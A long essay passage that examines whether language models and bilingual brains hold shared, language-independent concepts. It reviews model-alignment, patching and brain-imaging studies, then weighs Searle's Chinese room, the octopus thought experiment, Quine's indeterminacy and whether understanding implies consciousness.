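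The way to test it is to use meanings that English combines in one word and other languages keep apart. "Spring" can be a season or a coil of metal. Italian has "primavera" and "molla", Polish has "wiosna" and "sprężyna", and French has "printemps" and "ressort". A tester could proceed like this:

1. Save the states for the metal spring and for the season from Italian, Polish and Russian prompts, with no English in them.
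2. Average each set over the three languages and subtract the season from the coil.
3. Ask the model to translate "ilkbahar", the Turkish word for the season, into French. While it does so, add the difference to the state at the end of that word.

If the shared state encodes the English word "spring", the difference between the two averages is almost zero, and the model should still write "printemps". If it represents the concept, the difference contains what distinguishes a coil from a season, and the model should write "ressort" instead.

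The tester also needs a shuffled control, such as adding the difference between the two meanings of "bat", which should not produce "ressort". A failure would be hard to interpret, since adding a difference can disturb a state without cleanly changing its meaning. Success with many such words would rule out the possibility that the model is only pivoting through an English word.

The model might still have only a numbered dictionary entry for each sense of "spring", with no idea of what a spring is. To check, the tester can add the same difference while the model answers questions in Turkish about "ilkbahar". Its answers should now describe something that is made of metal, might be found in a mattress, and doesn't come after winter.

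## Compare separately trained models and bilingual brains

A model trained on German and French together has to represent both languages with the same parameters, and many of the same names appear in its German and French training text. Either could push it towards a shared code, but they can't explain why a model trained only on German might have similar internal representations to one trained only on French. That similarity would have to come from the languages themselves or from what people use them to talk about.

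Researchers have made similar comparisons between the brain's responses to different languages. With both models and brains, they ask whether the same meanings are related to one another in the same way. For example, if "dog" is close to "cat" and far from "rain" in English, they check whether the Spanish words are spaced the same way.

### Turning one map to fit another

Two separately trained models need not use the same numbers for the same thing, because each starts training from its own random numbers. Suppose one model knows English, the other knows German, and each internal state is only two numbers long, so we can plot it on graph paper.

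| Content | English model | German model |
|---|---|---|
| dog / Hund | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| cat / Katze | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| rain / Regen | (−2, 3) | (−3, −2) |

The distances between words are the same in both models. "Dog" is 1.4 from "cat" and 6.3 from "rain", and "Hund" is 1.4 from "Katze" and 6.3 from "Regen". The models seem to have nothing in common when compared number by number, and the English state for "rain" is even identical to the German state for "Katze". But a quarter turn anticlockwise, which moves each point (x, y) to (−y, x), puts all three English points exactly on the German ones.

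One known pair is enough to find this rotation, so the other two pairs can test it. If the German model had placed "Regen" next to "Hund", no rotation would have fitted all three pairs, because a rotation moves all the words together.

Real states are much longer, which gives a rotation more freedom. For states of 768 numbers, it has 768 × 767 / 2, or about 295,000, adjustable angles. Researchers therefore fit the rotation on thousands of translated sentences and test it on others. If xᵢ is the state for a sentence in one model and yᵢ the state for its translation in the other, the best rotation W makes this sum as small as possible:

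|x₁W − y₁|² + |x₂W − y₂|² + … + |xₙW − yₙ|²

(The usual method also allows W to mirror the map, but not to stretch it.)

A measure called centred kernel alignment compares two maps without finding the rotation. First subtract the average state in each model. Then, for every pair of sentences i and j, multiply their two states entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a high number if the states are alike. This produces a table K for one model and a table L for the other. The score is

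(sum of all Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ) / √(sum of all Kᵢⱼ² × sum of all Lᵢⱼ²)

It is 1 if the two tables show the same pattern, as they do for the three words above, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

### Models that have read only one language

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared nine small models from the Goldfish family. Each had 125 million parameters and was trained on about a gigabyte of text in one language, such as English, Hindi, Arabic or Japanese. Stray English made up at most 0.1% of the text in the other eight languages.

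The researchers ran translated sentences through all 36 pairs of models. At the last layer, the similarity score averaged 0.78 for true translations and 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that none was paired with its translation. Five larger models from different research groups gave almost the same result, 0.71 against 0.18. Individual words matched less well than sentences, at 0.38 against 0.03.

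The gap between true and shuffled pairs probably reflects more than the match in meaning that Zhou and colleagues take it to isolate. Long sentences usually have long translations, and sentences full of numbers have translations full of numbers, so shuffling breaks those matches too. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a few strongly varying components can dominate this kind of score.

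Their next test is harder to pass by matching lengths. For each pair of languages, they fitted a rotation on about 4,000 sentence pairs, applied it to the states for about 1,000 new sentences, and looked for the nearest state in the other model. The nearest state belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. Maps that could also stretch the states brought them closer to their targets on average, but the nearest state belonged to the correct translation only about 81% of the time.

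However, the nearest state may not be very close. In the middle layers, where retrieval worked best, the error remaining after rotation was 79–93% as large as the states. Zhou and colleagues argue that this error matters little because most of it lies in directions that the target model hardly uses. Even so, the two maps share a main layout but differ in many details.

The test sentences also make the task easier than it sounds. A model that represented only "dog", "man" and "biting", and not who bit whom, could still find the translation of "The dog bit the man" unless the candidates also included the translation of "The man bit the dog". Ordinary test sets rarely include such pairs.

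Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, found a much weaker match between three older models, trained separately on English, Chinese and French. They fitted rotations on half the sentences of *The Little Prince* and tested them on the other half. The rotated states correlated with their targets at only 0.115 on average, over and above what untrained models gave. Correlations aren't comparable with retrieval scores, and each fit used only 825 sentences. Still, the result counts against the idea that separately trained models' representations simply match once rotated.

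### Moving a capital city between models

Matching maps would be more impressive if one model could use a state from the other. Zhou and colleagues tested this by patching between models, using prompts about 30 countries and their capitals. For example, they took the English model's states at "France" in "The capital of France is" and applied the rotations already fitted. They then substituted the rotated states for the German model's states at "Japan" in "Die Hauptstadt von Japan ist", from a chosen layer to the last, and checked whether this made "Paris" more probable as the German model's next word.

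For German, this happened in 85% of 870 combinations. Across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rate ranged from 66% to 85%. When the replacement state came from the same model and needed no rotation, the rate ranged from 76% to 98%. Random states with similar overall statistics gave about 50%.

The rotation was fitted to whole sentences but also worked on single words in the middle of a prompt, which is good evidence that the match extends beyond the sentences used to find it. However, three features of the design make the result weaker than it looks from the percentages.

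People supplied the translated sentences used to fit the rotation. Neither model trained on these sentences, so they can't have made the maps similar. But the German model couldn't use the English states without the rotation. The experiment shows that a simple conversion between the models' states is possible, but not that either model contains one.

The researchers also chose the starting layer separately for each language, picking from eight candidates to get good results. Picking the best of eight raises a score somewhat even if the layers differ only by chance. In a follow-up with English and German, they fixed the layer in advance and the score for capitals was 79.7% instead of 85%, so the choice made only a modest difference there.

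The scoring matters most. Suppose the German model gives "Tokio" a probability of 40% and "Paris" 0.10% before the swap, then 39% and 0.12% after it. This counts as a success, although the model would still answer "Tokio". The 66–85% figures therefore don't establish the abstract's claim that the prediction flips to the English model's answer. Zhou and colleagues mention a stricter measure, which they use to reject one of the maps that could stretch. It requires "Paris" to gain more than "Tokio", but it doesn't require the answer to change.

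The follow-up covered other kinds of fact as well:

| Fact | German state | Rotated English state | Random state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| Country of a city | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Continent of a country | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| City of a landmark | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Inventor of an invention | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

The result for continents is one of the clearer successes, even though 53.3% is close to half, because random states almost always made the right continent less probable. For inventors, the English state did better than the German model's own state. With only 56 combinations, a difference in that direction is probably due to chance.

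*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, a similar study of Goldfish models, reports that patching works without rotation. But Zhou and colleagues found that unrotated states did worse than random ones. Their retrieval score of 0.2% without rotation also makes it hard to see how a raw English state could carry its meaning into another model. Until someone explains the disagreement, the rotated results are safer to rely on.

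### Do all models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their internal states converge on a shared representation of reality. They named it after Plato's idea that what we see are shadows of something more real. A model trained on pictures and a model trained on text would then become alike because pictures and text record the same world.

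Some of Zhou and colleagues' results fit this. Similarity between languages rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and models that predicted their own language better also matched each other better.

However, the best predictor of how well two models matched was how similar their languages' grammars were (grammatical distance and model similarity had a correlation of −0.64). Reality doesn't change with word order, so some of what the models share is presumably grammar. Speakers of related languages may also write about more of the same things, and the data can't separate these explanations.

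Critics have also questioned the measurements. According to Zhou and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that larger models score as more alike partly because of their size. After correcting for this effect, they found that only the similarity in which items are close neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues found that even this similarity can depend on how many items the test includes. Convergence on a rough layout is well supported for the languages tested, but the evidence here comes nowhere near establishing convergence on a single complete model of reality.

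### Neurons that change while the map stays

The hippocampus, deep in the brain and best known for its role in memory, also responds to the meanings of words. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in the journal Cell that recorded hundreds of individual neurons there. Doctors had placed electrodes in the brains of four people to find the source of their epileptic seizures. All four had learned English and Spanish by about age five and used both daily. They listened to about two hours of matched stories and podcasts in each language, read short phrases aloud, and talked with native speakers.

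Usually only a handful of neurons in every hundred responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra". Most neurons were tuned to different meanings in English and Spanish, and the two sets of meanings could be almost unrelated.

The researchers then treated the combined activity of all the neurons for each word as a point in space, much like a model's internal state. This time the languages matched, in that words close together in English had translations close together in Spanish. Nearly the same neurons contributed to both sets of points, but the Spanish set was rotated relative to the English one. Yan suggests that the rotation stops the two languages from interfering with each other.

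In Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, one of the senior researchers compares this to playing a song in another key. The notes change, but the intervals between them stay the same. The team still found the shared map after excluding the few neurons that responded alike in both languages.

Someone who looked only at single neurons would have concluded that the two languages share very little. Comparing the models number by number in the invented table of "dog", "cat" and "rain" hides their similarity in the same way.

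The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. It covers four people, all with epilepsy, and two related languages. The matched stories may also account for part of the agreement. If "perro" occurs in the same scenes as "dog", activity that reflects the scene will make the two maps more alike, although this wouldn't apply to the unscripted conversations. Unlike the Goldfish models, these people had also spent most of their lives using both languages in the same world, with plenty of chances to connect them.

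### The same regions, with shifted meanings

Functional MRI covers far more of the brain than electrodes do, but in less detail, because it tracks changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. In *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) used it to compare English and Chinese, which share neither script nor ancestry. The following figures come from an earlier version of this study in Catherine Chen's dissertation.

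In Chen (2024), *Modeling the Structure of the Human Semantic System*, six native Chinese speakers fluent in English read the same stories in both languages, for over two hours in each. The researchers estimated which meanings went with higher activity in each block of brain tissue, and sorted these preferences into five groups: family, communication, thinking, places, and numbers or names. On average across the six people, 81% of the blocks whose activity they could predict well fell into the same group in both languages, and the figure was over 70% for each person. A formula fitted to the English data also predicted responses to the Chinese stories, and vice versa.

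Within these groups, some regions leaned towards numbers and collections in English and towards actions and relationships in Chinese, while others did the opposite. Chen gives the hypothetical example of a location that responds to words about places in both languages, but more to "distance" in one and "navigation" in the other. The shifts were largely consistent between people, so they aren't just noise.

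This fits Brysbaert and Duyck's objection that some of a word's meaning is specific to its language. But six people read translations of the same stories, and English was everyone's second language, so the shifts could reflect differences between a first and a second language as well as between Chinese and English.

Chen's finding that most locations kept their preferences may be compatible with Yan's finding that most neurons didn't. The two studies looked at different parts of the brain, and one block in a scan averages over so many neurons that their individual preferences could change while the average stayed much the same.

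### People who don't share a language

Bilingual people can connect their languages through translation. In 2012, Uri Hasson's group removed that possibility by comparing people who speak different languages. When English speakers who knew no Russian heard a story in Russian, their brain activity resembled that of Russian speakers only in areas that process sound. When each group heard the story in its own language, their shared understanding of it made their brain activity similar in frontal, temporal and parietal areas instead.

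Zada and colleagues extended this to 49 English, 35 Chinese and 29 French listeners, who heard *The Little Prince* in their own language. They used a model trained only on English to fit formulas that predict an English listener's brain activity from the English text. The predictions also matched the activity of Chinese and French listeners at the same points in the story, though slightly less well. This shows that people respond similarly to the same story in different languages. It's weaker evidence about the structure of their concepts, because everyone was following the same events.

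In *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*, de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by using different passages. They fitted formulas that predict brain activity from the states of 20 multilingual language models, which served as a common code. A formula fitted on 11 languages could predict responses to a twelfth, even one from another family. In a second study, formulas fitted partly on English readers and listeners predicted the responses of people who spoke nine further languages. The preprint's abstract reports samples of 24 and 27 people, so each language had only two or three. Veerakone (2026) reports in *Many languages, one common neural code* that Nature Neuroscience published the full study in November 2026.

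Word length and word frequency didn't explain the transfer, and neither did similarity in grammar or sound. De Varda and colleagues conclude that the shared part is probably meaning.

The first version of the study drew detailed criticism in *Open reviews* (2025). The reviewer found the results compelling overall but raised several concerns, some of which the published version may have answered:

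- The analysis left out people whose responses didn't correlate with those of others hearing the same passage, apparently about two-thirds of the original group.
- An English task located each person's language areas, which could favour tissue that responds alike to several languages.
- The formulas for new languages had more, and more varied, training data than those fitted within one language, so the two kinds of score weren't strictly comparable.
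- The researchers averaged the whole language network into a single series of measurements over time.

The averaging limits what the result can show about concepts. A single series shows when the network was more active, but not what the sentence was about. Two languages could share a formula because dense or surprising sentences increase the network's activity in both. The control for word frequency rules out the simplest version of that explanation, but a sentence of common words can still be surprising.

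### Sharing depends on what people do with a word

All these people were following a story or talking to someone. When people read a word without thinking much about its meaning, the overlap between languages may disappear. Sheikh, Carreiras and Soto (2021), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms supporting the generalization of concepts across languages*, scanned people as they processed written words either shallowly or more deeply, and trained a program to tell from the brain activity which category a word belonged to.

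With shallow processing, the program could identify the category within each language, but what it learned from one language didn't work for the other. With deeper processing, what it learned did carry over in several brain regions. The program's success within each language shows that the shallow condition wasn't just noise, but deeper processing might still produce stronger signals, which are easier to detect across languages.

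In *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations*, Van de Putte, De Baene and colleagues (2018) used only tasks that require meaning. Twenty-two Dutch–French bilinguals named pictures of ten things, read the words for them, and heard the words. They judged whether each thing was alive when they read its name, and whether it was bigger than a football when they heard it. A program trained on brain activity for Dutch words like "maan" (moon) could identify French words like "lune" from brain activity. The researchers chose translations that share no sounds or letters, so resemblance between the words can't explain this.

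The brain regions that allowed the match differed between tasks. For reading and listening, they included areas that control movement. People answered by pressing a left or right button, and the answer was the same for "maan" and "lune", so the program may have detected some of the finger movements along with the concepts.

So a bilingual person may have a shared representation and use it to judge whether the moon is alive, but not while skimming a word list. This agrees with Ferré and colleagues' finding that translations come to mind in some tasks and not in others. A tester who finds no shared state in a model should likewise check whether the task called for using the meaning.

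### A matching map that nothing uses

As with the 2018 translation programs, links learned from parallel text can't explain the match between the Goldfish models. Visual similarity can't either, because written English resembles neither Arabic nor Chinese. The same contents are related to one another in similar ways across languages, as the account of concept-mediated translation predicts.

But two models' maps can match while reflecting the world only through text. If someone swapped "Hund" and "Katze" throughout the German training text, the rotation that fits the rest of the vocabulary would match the English "dog" to "Katze", because "Katze" would now appear in the sentences about barking. The maps resemble the real arrangement of things to the extent that people write accurately about the world, and a simple table of which words occur together would reproduce some of the same arrangement.

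A system also doesn't have to use the similarity that researchers find in it. Tables of train times and road distances between towns give similar maps because both depend on where the towns are, but neither table can plan a journey. The English and German Goldfish models have similar maps, but neither can translate "Hund". A similarity can go unused even within one model, as it did in the model that Gaber and colleagues trained on two copies of English.

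The brain studies have the same gap. Yan's four bilinguals could translate, but the researchers recorded them listening, reading aloud and talking. Nobody altered the map to see whether that would change a translation.

We can conclude even less about how models or brains work from the likeness between them. Yan's team found that the arrangement of words in the hippocampus resembled the arrangement in mBERT, a multilingual language model, though mBERT gave more weight to spelling, such as the letters that "universe" and "universo" share. A shared map is therefore a plausible general solution for any system that handles several languages. But two systems can arrange words alike and still combine them differently. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models and brains organised meaning differently when it depended on word order, as in "the dog bit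 the man" and "the man bit the dog".

Those two sentences would test separately trained models better than capital cities do. A tester could take the English model's state for each sentence, rotate it into the German model, and have that model complete "Gebissen hat der …" (the one that bit was the …). She would choose the layer in advance and count only the word the model writes. The German model should write "Hund" for one sentence and "Mann" for the other.

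## What a shared concept would and would not show about understanding and mind

Suppose a model does well on all of these tests. It translates the invented idiom correctly, recalls in Portuguese what it read only in Finnish, and turns "ilkbahar" into a metal spring after the swap. It then has abstraction in the full sense. Getting from there to a conscious mind takes two further premises:

1. A system that holds and uses contents in this way understands them.
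2. A system that understands is conscious.

No translation experiment tests either premise. The first depends on what understanding is, and the second on how understanding relates to experience. Two people can therefore agree about every swapped state and still disagree about whether the model understands anything.

### Searle's room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale had programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. This wasn't stated in the story, so the program relied on a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

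Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing a computer program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching characters by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are a description of restaurants, a story and some questions, and the characters he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English ones. Since he could follow any program's rules without understanding Chinese, he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

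Searle's Chinese room argument covers more than direct mapping between symbols, even though the room looks like an example of it. Schank's programs, which Searle was criticizing, converted sentences into a representation of what happened, and Searle applied his conclusion to any formal principles. Finding a shared code inside a model therefore doesn't refute him.

The man in the room would fail one of the earlier tests, though. If someone tells him in Chinese about the burnt hamburger and asks him in English what happened, he can't answer, whereas a model with good cross-lingual transfer can. But the example is easy to fix. Suppose the rulebook also covers Korean, which he can't read either, and converts sentences in both languages into the same numbered entries. With this shared code, he can answer new questions in Korean about a story told in Chinese, even though he still understands neither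 language.

### Which replies depend on internal states?

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. If someone claims that a "subsystem" inside the man now understands Chinese, Searle replies that this subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", whereas the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers.

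"Knowing which squiggle follows which" describes direct mapping fairly well, but it poorly describes a model that uses one state for BOOK both to find the Chinese word and to write a definition in English. The example is also persuasive in large part because the man understands one language and not the other. That contrast largely disappears in a model that uses the same states for both languages, so the model probably understands both or neither. We can't tell which from the experiments, because none of them shows that the state for hamburgers refers to hamburgers.

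The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts a 1961 Soviet short story that applies the same idea to translation. For four hours, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium do small calculations and pass the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have together translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that no thinking took place, but the students' ignorance is weak evidence for this, since no single neuron in a human translator's brain knows Portuguese either. Their ignorance also doesn't show whether the calculation used a concept. A researcher could find that out by swapping some of the students' numbers and reading the resulting Russian.

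Another reply is that running the program might create a mind distinct from both the man and the room. The philosopher David Cole imagined a program that answers questions in Chinese and in Korean, where the answerer in each language has its own memories and beliefs and denies knowing the other language. He argued that this behaviour would point to two minds. In tests of transfer, the model that Gaber and colleagues trained on two copies of English resembled Cole's program, because it could not use in one copy what it had learned in the other. A model with shared states looks more like a single answerer, but this helps to count minds only if such models have minds.

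Supporters of the "robot reply" would connect the program to cameras and robotic arms. Searle answered that the cameras would only send the man more symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man passing notes is the wrong kind of link to the world, and that other kinds might work. Researchers can examine a model's internal states to see whether words and pictures activate the same representation. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. This goes further than a match between languages, because light from the bridge itself produced the photographs.

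In the "brain simulator reply", the program copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined replacing the neurons with water pipes and valves, and argued that such a copy has the brain's formal structure but not its power to produce understanding. On this view, the similar maps in models and bilingual brains are no evidence of understanding, because they are similarities of structure. Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that the same reasoning could mislead people about light. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves but sees no glow, and might wrongly conclude that light can't be electromagnetic waves. Our intuition that pipes and valves can't produce understanding may be just as unreliable.

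Searle's Chinese room is a good argument against inferring understanding from output alone. It is much weaker as a proof that running a program is never enough for understanding, because it relies on what the man in the room notices, and he may be only one part of the process. Searle also didn't specify which powers of the brain matter, so nobody can check whether a computer has them.

### An octopus with a second cable

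In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk, but when the other islander reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot give useful advice.

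Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so that part of the story no longer holds. The rest doesn't depend on how well the octopus chats. It has never seen a coconut, and if one washed up next to a melon, it couldn't tell which the islanders had been discussing. The octopus lacks a link between words and things, which philosophers call "grounding".

Suppose the octopus had a second cable, between two islands where people speak Polish. If it lined up its two maps of words, it could translate "coconut" as "kokos" and still fail to pick out a coconut. Matching two languages connects them to each other, but both might remain unconnected to anything else.

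Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, but do not show, that meaning depends on reference. "Justice" doesn't name an object anyone could point to. No perpetual motion machine can exist, but the phrase is still meaningful. A postage stamp could be made of glass, bigger than a house, or entirely electronic, and its connection with paying, letters and delivery would still make it a stamp. On this theory, a concept's meaning comes mostly from its role among other concepts, and reference is one optional part of that role.

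If that is right, the internal tests provide direct evidence about meaning. Piantadosi and Hill argue that only the relations among a model's internal states can determine what a word means in the model, not its training text or design. A shared concept that a model uses correctly in many tasks would already be a partial understanding, much as people partly understood water before they knew it was H₂O.

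Their examples show that a *single* word can have meaning without a referent. It is less clear that a whole vocabulary can, since the role of "stamp" depends on letters and payments, which people have handled. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) counts all relations among words as syntax, including the roles that Piantadosi and Hill describe, and reserves "semantics" for relations to the world. Part of this disagreement is about terminology, but the two sides would also want different tests. Asking the octopus what people do with coconuts would test its grasp of the word's role, while asking it to fetch one would test whether it can connect the word to the world.

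The computer scientist Anders Søgaard argued in 2023 that text alone may be enough to learn what words refer to. People everywhere write about the same world, so patterns in their words should resemble patterns in the things they describe. Some models' states for colour words are arranged much like the colours people see, and their states for place names partly reproduce a map. If words and perceptions are arranged similarly enough, a system could match them as the 2018 programs matched two languages. Even the man in Searle's room might notice that some characters arrive only in the morning and guess what they mean.

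Grounding might need very little extra information. According to Piantadosi and Hill, a few examples are enough for language models to match their colour words to real colours. But a text-only model has no perceptions to line up with its words, so the researcher has to supply the other map, as Zhou and colleagues supplied the rotation between their English and German models. Many current chatbots also train on images, so researchers can test the link directly in those models.

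A model's words might also refer to things, whatever its internal states, because the people who wrote its training text had seen those things. Hilary Putnam pointed out that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. But the words of a program that translates by direct mapping could refer in the same way, so this kind of reference doesn't show understanding.

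### What the second-language analogy proves

The traveller with the Hungarian phrasebook already knows what a station is, so learning that "állomás" means "station" solves most of the problem at once. A link to another language wouldn't help a system that has no concepts in any language. The analogy starts with a learner who has concepts, but whether the model has them is in dispute, so the analogy can't show that the model lacks them.

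Searle wrote that he understood English well, French less well, German still less and Chinese not at all, and that a computer's understanding is zero, rather than partial like his German. Someone who agrees with him about computers shouldn't rely on the comparison with language learners, because it suggests that computers understand partially.

The traveller also knows very few sentences. Among real people, Nigel Richards may have come closest to mastering a language's forms without their meanings. Richards, a New Zealander, won the French-language world Scrabble championship in 2015 after memorising thousands of French words, but he couldn't hold a conversation in the language. Scrabble rewards only spelling, though. Nobody has learned by rote to translate new contracts and poems, so we have no human example of how far rote learning could go.

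The analogy still proves that we can't infer from a correct sentence that the speaker grasps its parts. One schoolchild who says "comment t'appelles-tu?" perfectly but can't find the "you" in it is enough to refute that inference for any speaker. But the example doesn't show how a particular model produced its output, just as one pupil's rote French doesn't show that the rest of the class is reciting.

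Alan Turing noted in 1950 that examiners use oral questioning to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his imagined example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The follow-up questions about the piano and the letter of apology can likewise expose recitation, but they can't settle whether a system that answers them all has understood.

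### The charge of double standards

People who translate a contract into plain English normally get credit for having understood it. When a model does the same, critics often call it mimicry. The neurobiologist Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, argues that this is an old mistake, in which people first decide what kind of being can think and then explain away any evidence to the contrary. One of his examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose poems prominent citizens would accept as hers only after questioning her in 1772. Thomas Jefferson later conceded that the poems existed but denied that she was a poet. (Gilestro compares only the form of the reasoning, not the wrongs involved.)

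Gilestro asks sceptics to specify in advance what would change their minds, using a test that someone could run and that applies equally to people and animals. This is a reasonable demand, and the room argument doesn't meet it. Searle accepted that we would attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but only until we learned that a program controlled it. Yet as Rapaport points out, one can also describe a human speaker as merely firing neurons, and nobody takes that to show that people don't understand. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas make a similar point about pattern matching.

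The best answer to the charge is that the same output can be different evidence when it comes from systems with different histories. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the output if the system used the meaning / chance of the output if it didn't)

With invented numbers:

| Output | Chance if it used the meaning | Chance if it didn't | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
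| *Don Quixote*'s opening, translated by a person who has never seen a translation | 90% | 2% | 45 |
| The same passage, translated by a model that has read several translations | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| The new piano idiom with all its follow-up questions, answered by either | 80% | 5% | 16 |

A critic can be impressed by the person in the first row and not by the model in the second without applying a double standard, because a person who had memorised a published translation would also belong in the second row. But a critic who accepts the third row for people and rejects it for models has to explain how a model could pass without using the meaning.

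Gilestro agrees that a system's history is evidence, but some of his examples need a closer look at that history. In one study, six models agreed with experts' ratings of news sources 85–97% of the time, while ordinary people did no better than chance, yet the researchers called the models' success an illusion of knowledge. Gilestro sees that judgment as bias. But people discuss the reputations of news outlets all over the web, so the models may have read the answers. His bumblebee example is better. The bees watched another bee roll a distant ball to a target, then rolled the nearest ball instead, which copying alone wouldn't explain.

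Double standards can also favour models. A person who writes a fluent sentence has usually spent a lifetime dealing with the things it describes. Giving a model the same credit for the sentence ignores this difference, which Gilestro himself lists among the strongest grounds for doubt.

### Is there one concept to find?

All of this assumes that a sentence and its translation have the same content. The philosopher W. V. Quine questioned that assumption in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated before. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so pointing can't show which of these the word means. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first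 have to translate the speaker's phrase for "is the same as". If she translates it as "belongs with", she can still translate "gavagai" as "rabbit part". Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still disagree, and that there would be no fact about which was right.

Quine considered only behaviour, so reading internal states adds a new kind of evidence. It could show, for example, that a model uses one state for rabbits and another for ears and paws. But to label the first state RABBIT rather than UNDETACHED RABBIT PARTS, a researcher still has to interpret what the model does with it, and both labels fit. Swapping states can therefore rule out some translation manuals, but more than one will still fit. This problem is no special reason to deny that models have concepts, because Quine thought it also arose between speakers of English.

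The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more optimistic use of Quine's work. Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt cited it to show that we are never quite certain that another person understands, then argued that machines are the easier case because we can look inside them. Looking inside does make it easier to see how a machine gets from input to output, but it doesn't help us decide whether a word means rabbits or rabbit parts.

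Real languages raise a more practical problem. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, discuss what counts as knowing how to do something:

| Case | English speakers who say the person knows how | Japanese speakers who say so |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned about skiing from books and videos but has never skied | 19% | 68% |
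| Can suddenly sing well by artificial means, without training | 79% | 17% |

They attribute the gap to the languages. The usual Japanese phrase seems to be about knowing how one *should* do a thing, while the English phrase is more about being able to do it. Cultural differences could also play a part, but a single cultural difference would have to push the answers in opposite directions in the two cases. Asking bilingual people in both languages would be a better check.

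If the explanation is right, "She knows how to ski" could be false in English while its standard translation is true in Japanese. A model that used the same concept of knowing how in both languages would then give the wrong answer in at least one of them. Mizumoto and colleagues found that leading chatbots disagreed with one another on such cases and were also individually inconsistent. They argue that developers must choose between giving the same answer in every language and giving the answer that each language's speakers would give.

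For judging abstraction, the two aims are compatible. A tester can ask in both languages whether the woman has ever been on snow, whether she could describe a turn and whether she would fall over, and the answers should match across languages. If the tester then asks whether the woman knows how to ski, the answers should differ. A model that answers this way has kept the situation constant and applied each language's own concept to it, as a good bilingual person does. Complete agreement between languages is therefore the wrong standard for concepts like this one.

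### From understanding to consciousness

The second premise, that whatever understands is conscious, is also disputable. By 2010 Searle was describing his argument as one about consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original version doesn't directly support a conclusion about consciousness. A program might understand language without experiencing anything, and a robot might have experiences like a dog's without understanding language. Daniel Dennett accused Searle of confusing meaning with awareness of meaning.

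People use some meanings without awareness. In several experiments, words shown too briefly to notice sped up responses to related words, though researchers dispute how much people can understand this way. Hofstadter described his own halo of scenarios as mostly unconscious. So even in people, evidence that a concept is active isn't evidence that they are experiencing it.

Swapping states shows only what a state does, so it can't establish whether there is any experience. Philosophers imagine "zombies", creatures that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. If zombies are possible, swapping states in a zombie's brain would give the same results as in anyone else's. Someone who thinks consciousness consists in the right functional organisation would reject zombies and find internal states relevant, but would still need a reason to think that a language-independent concept of a lemon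 is the right kind of organisation.

One could also ask the model whether it understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT answered in 2024 that it understood English words, then agreed minutes later that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. These answers contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, and both resemble things people have written about computers.

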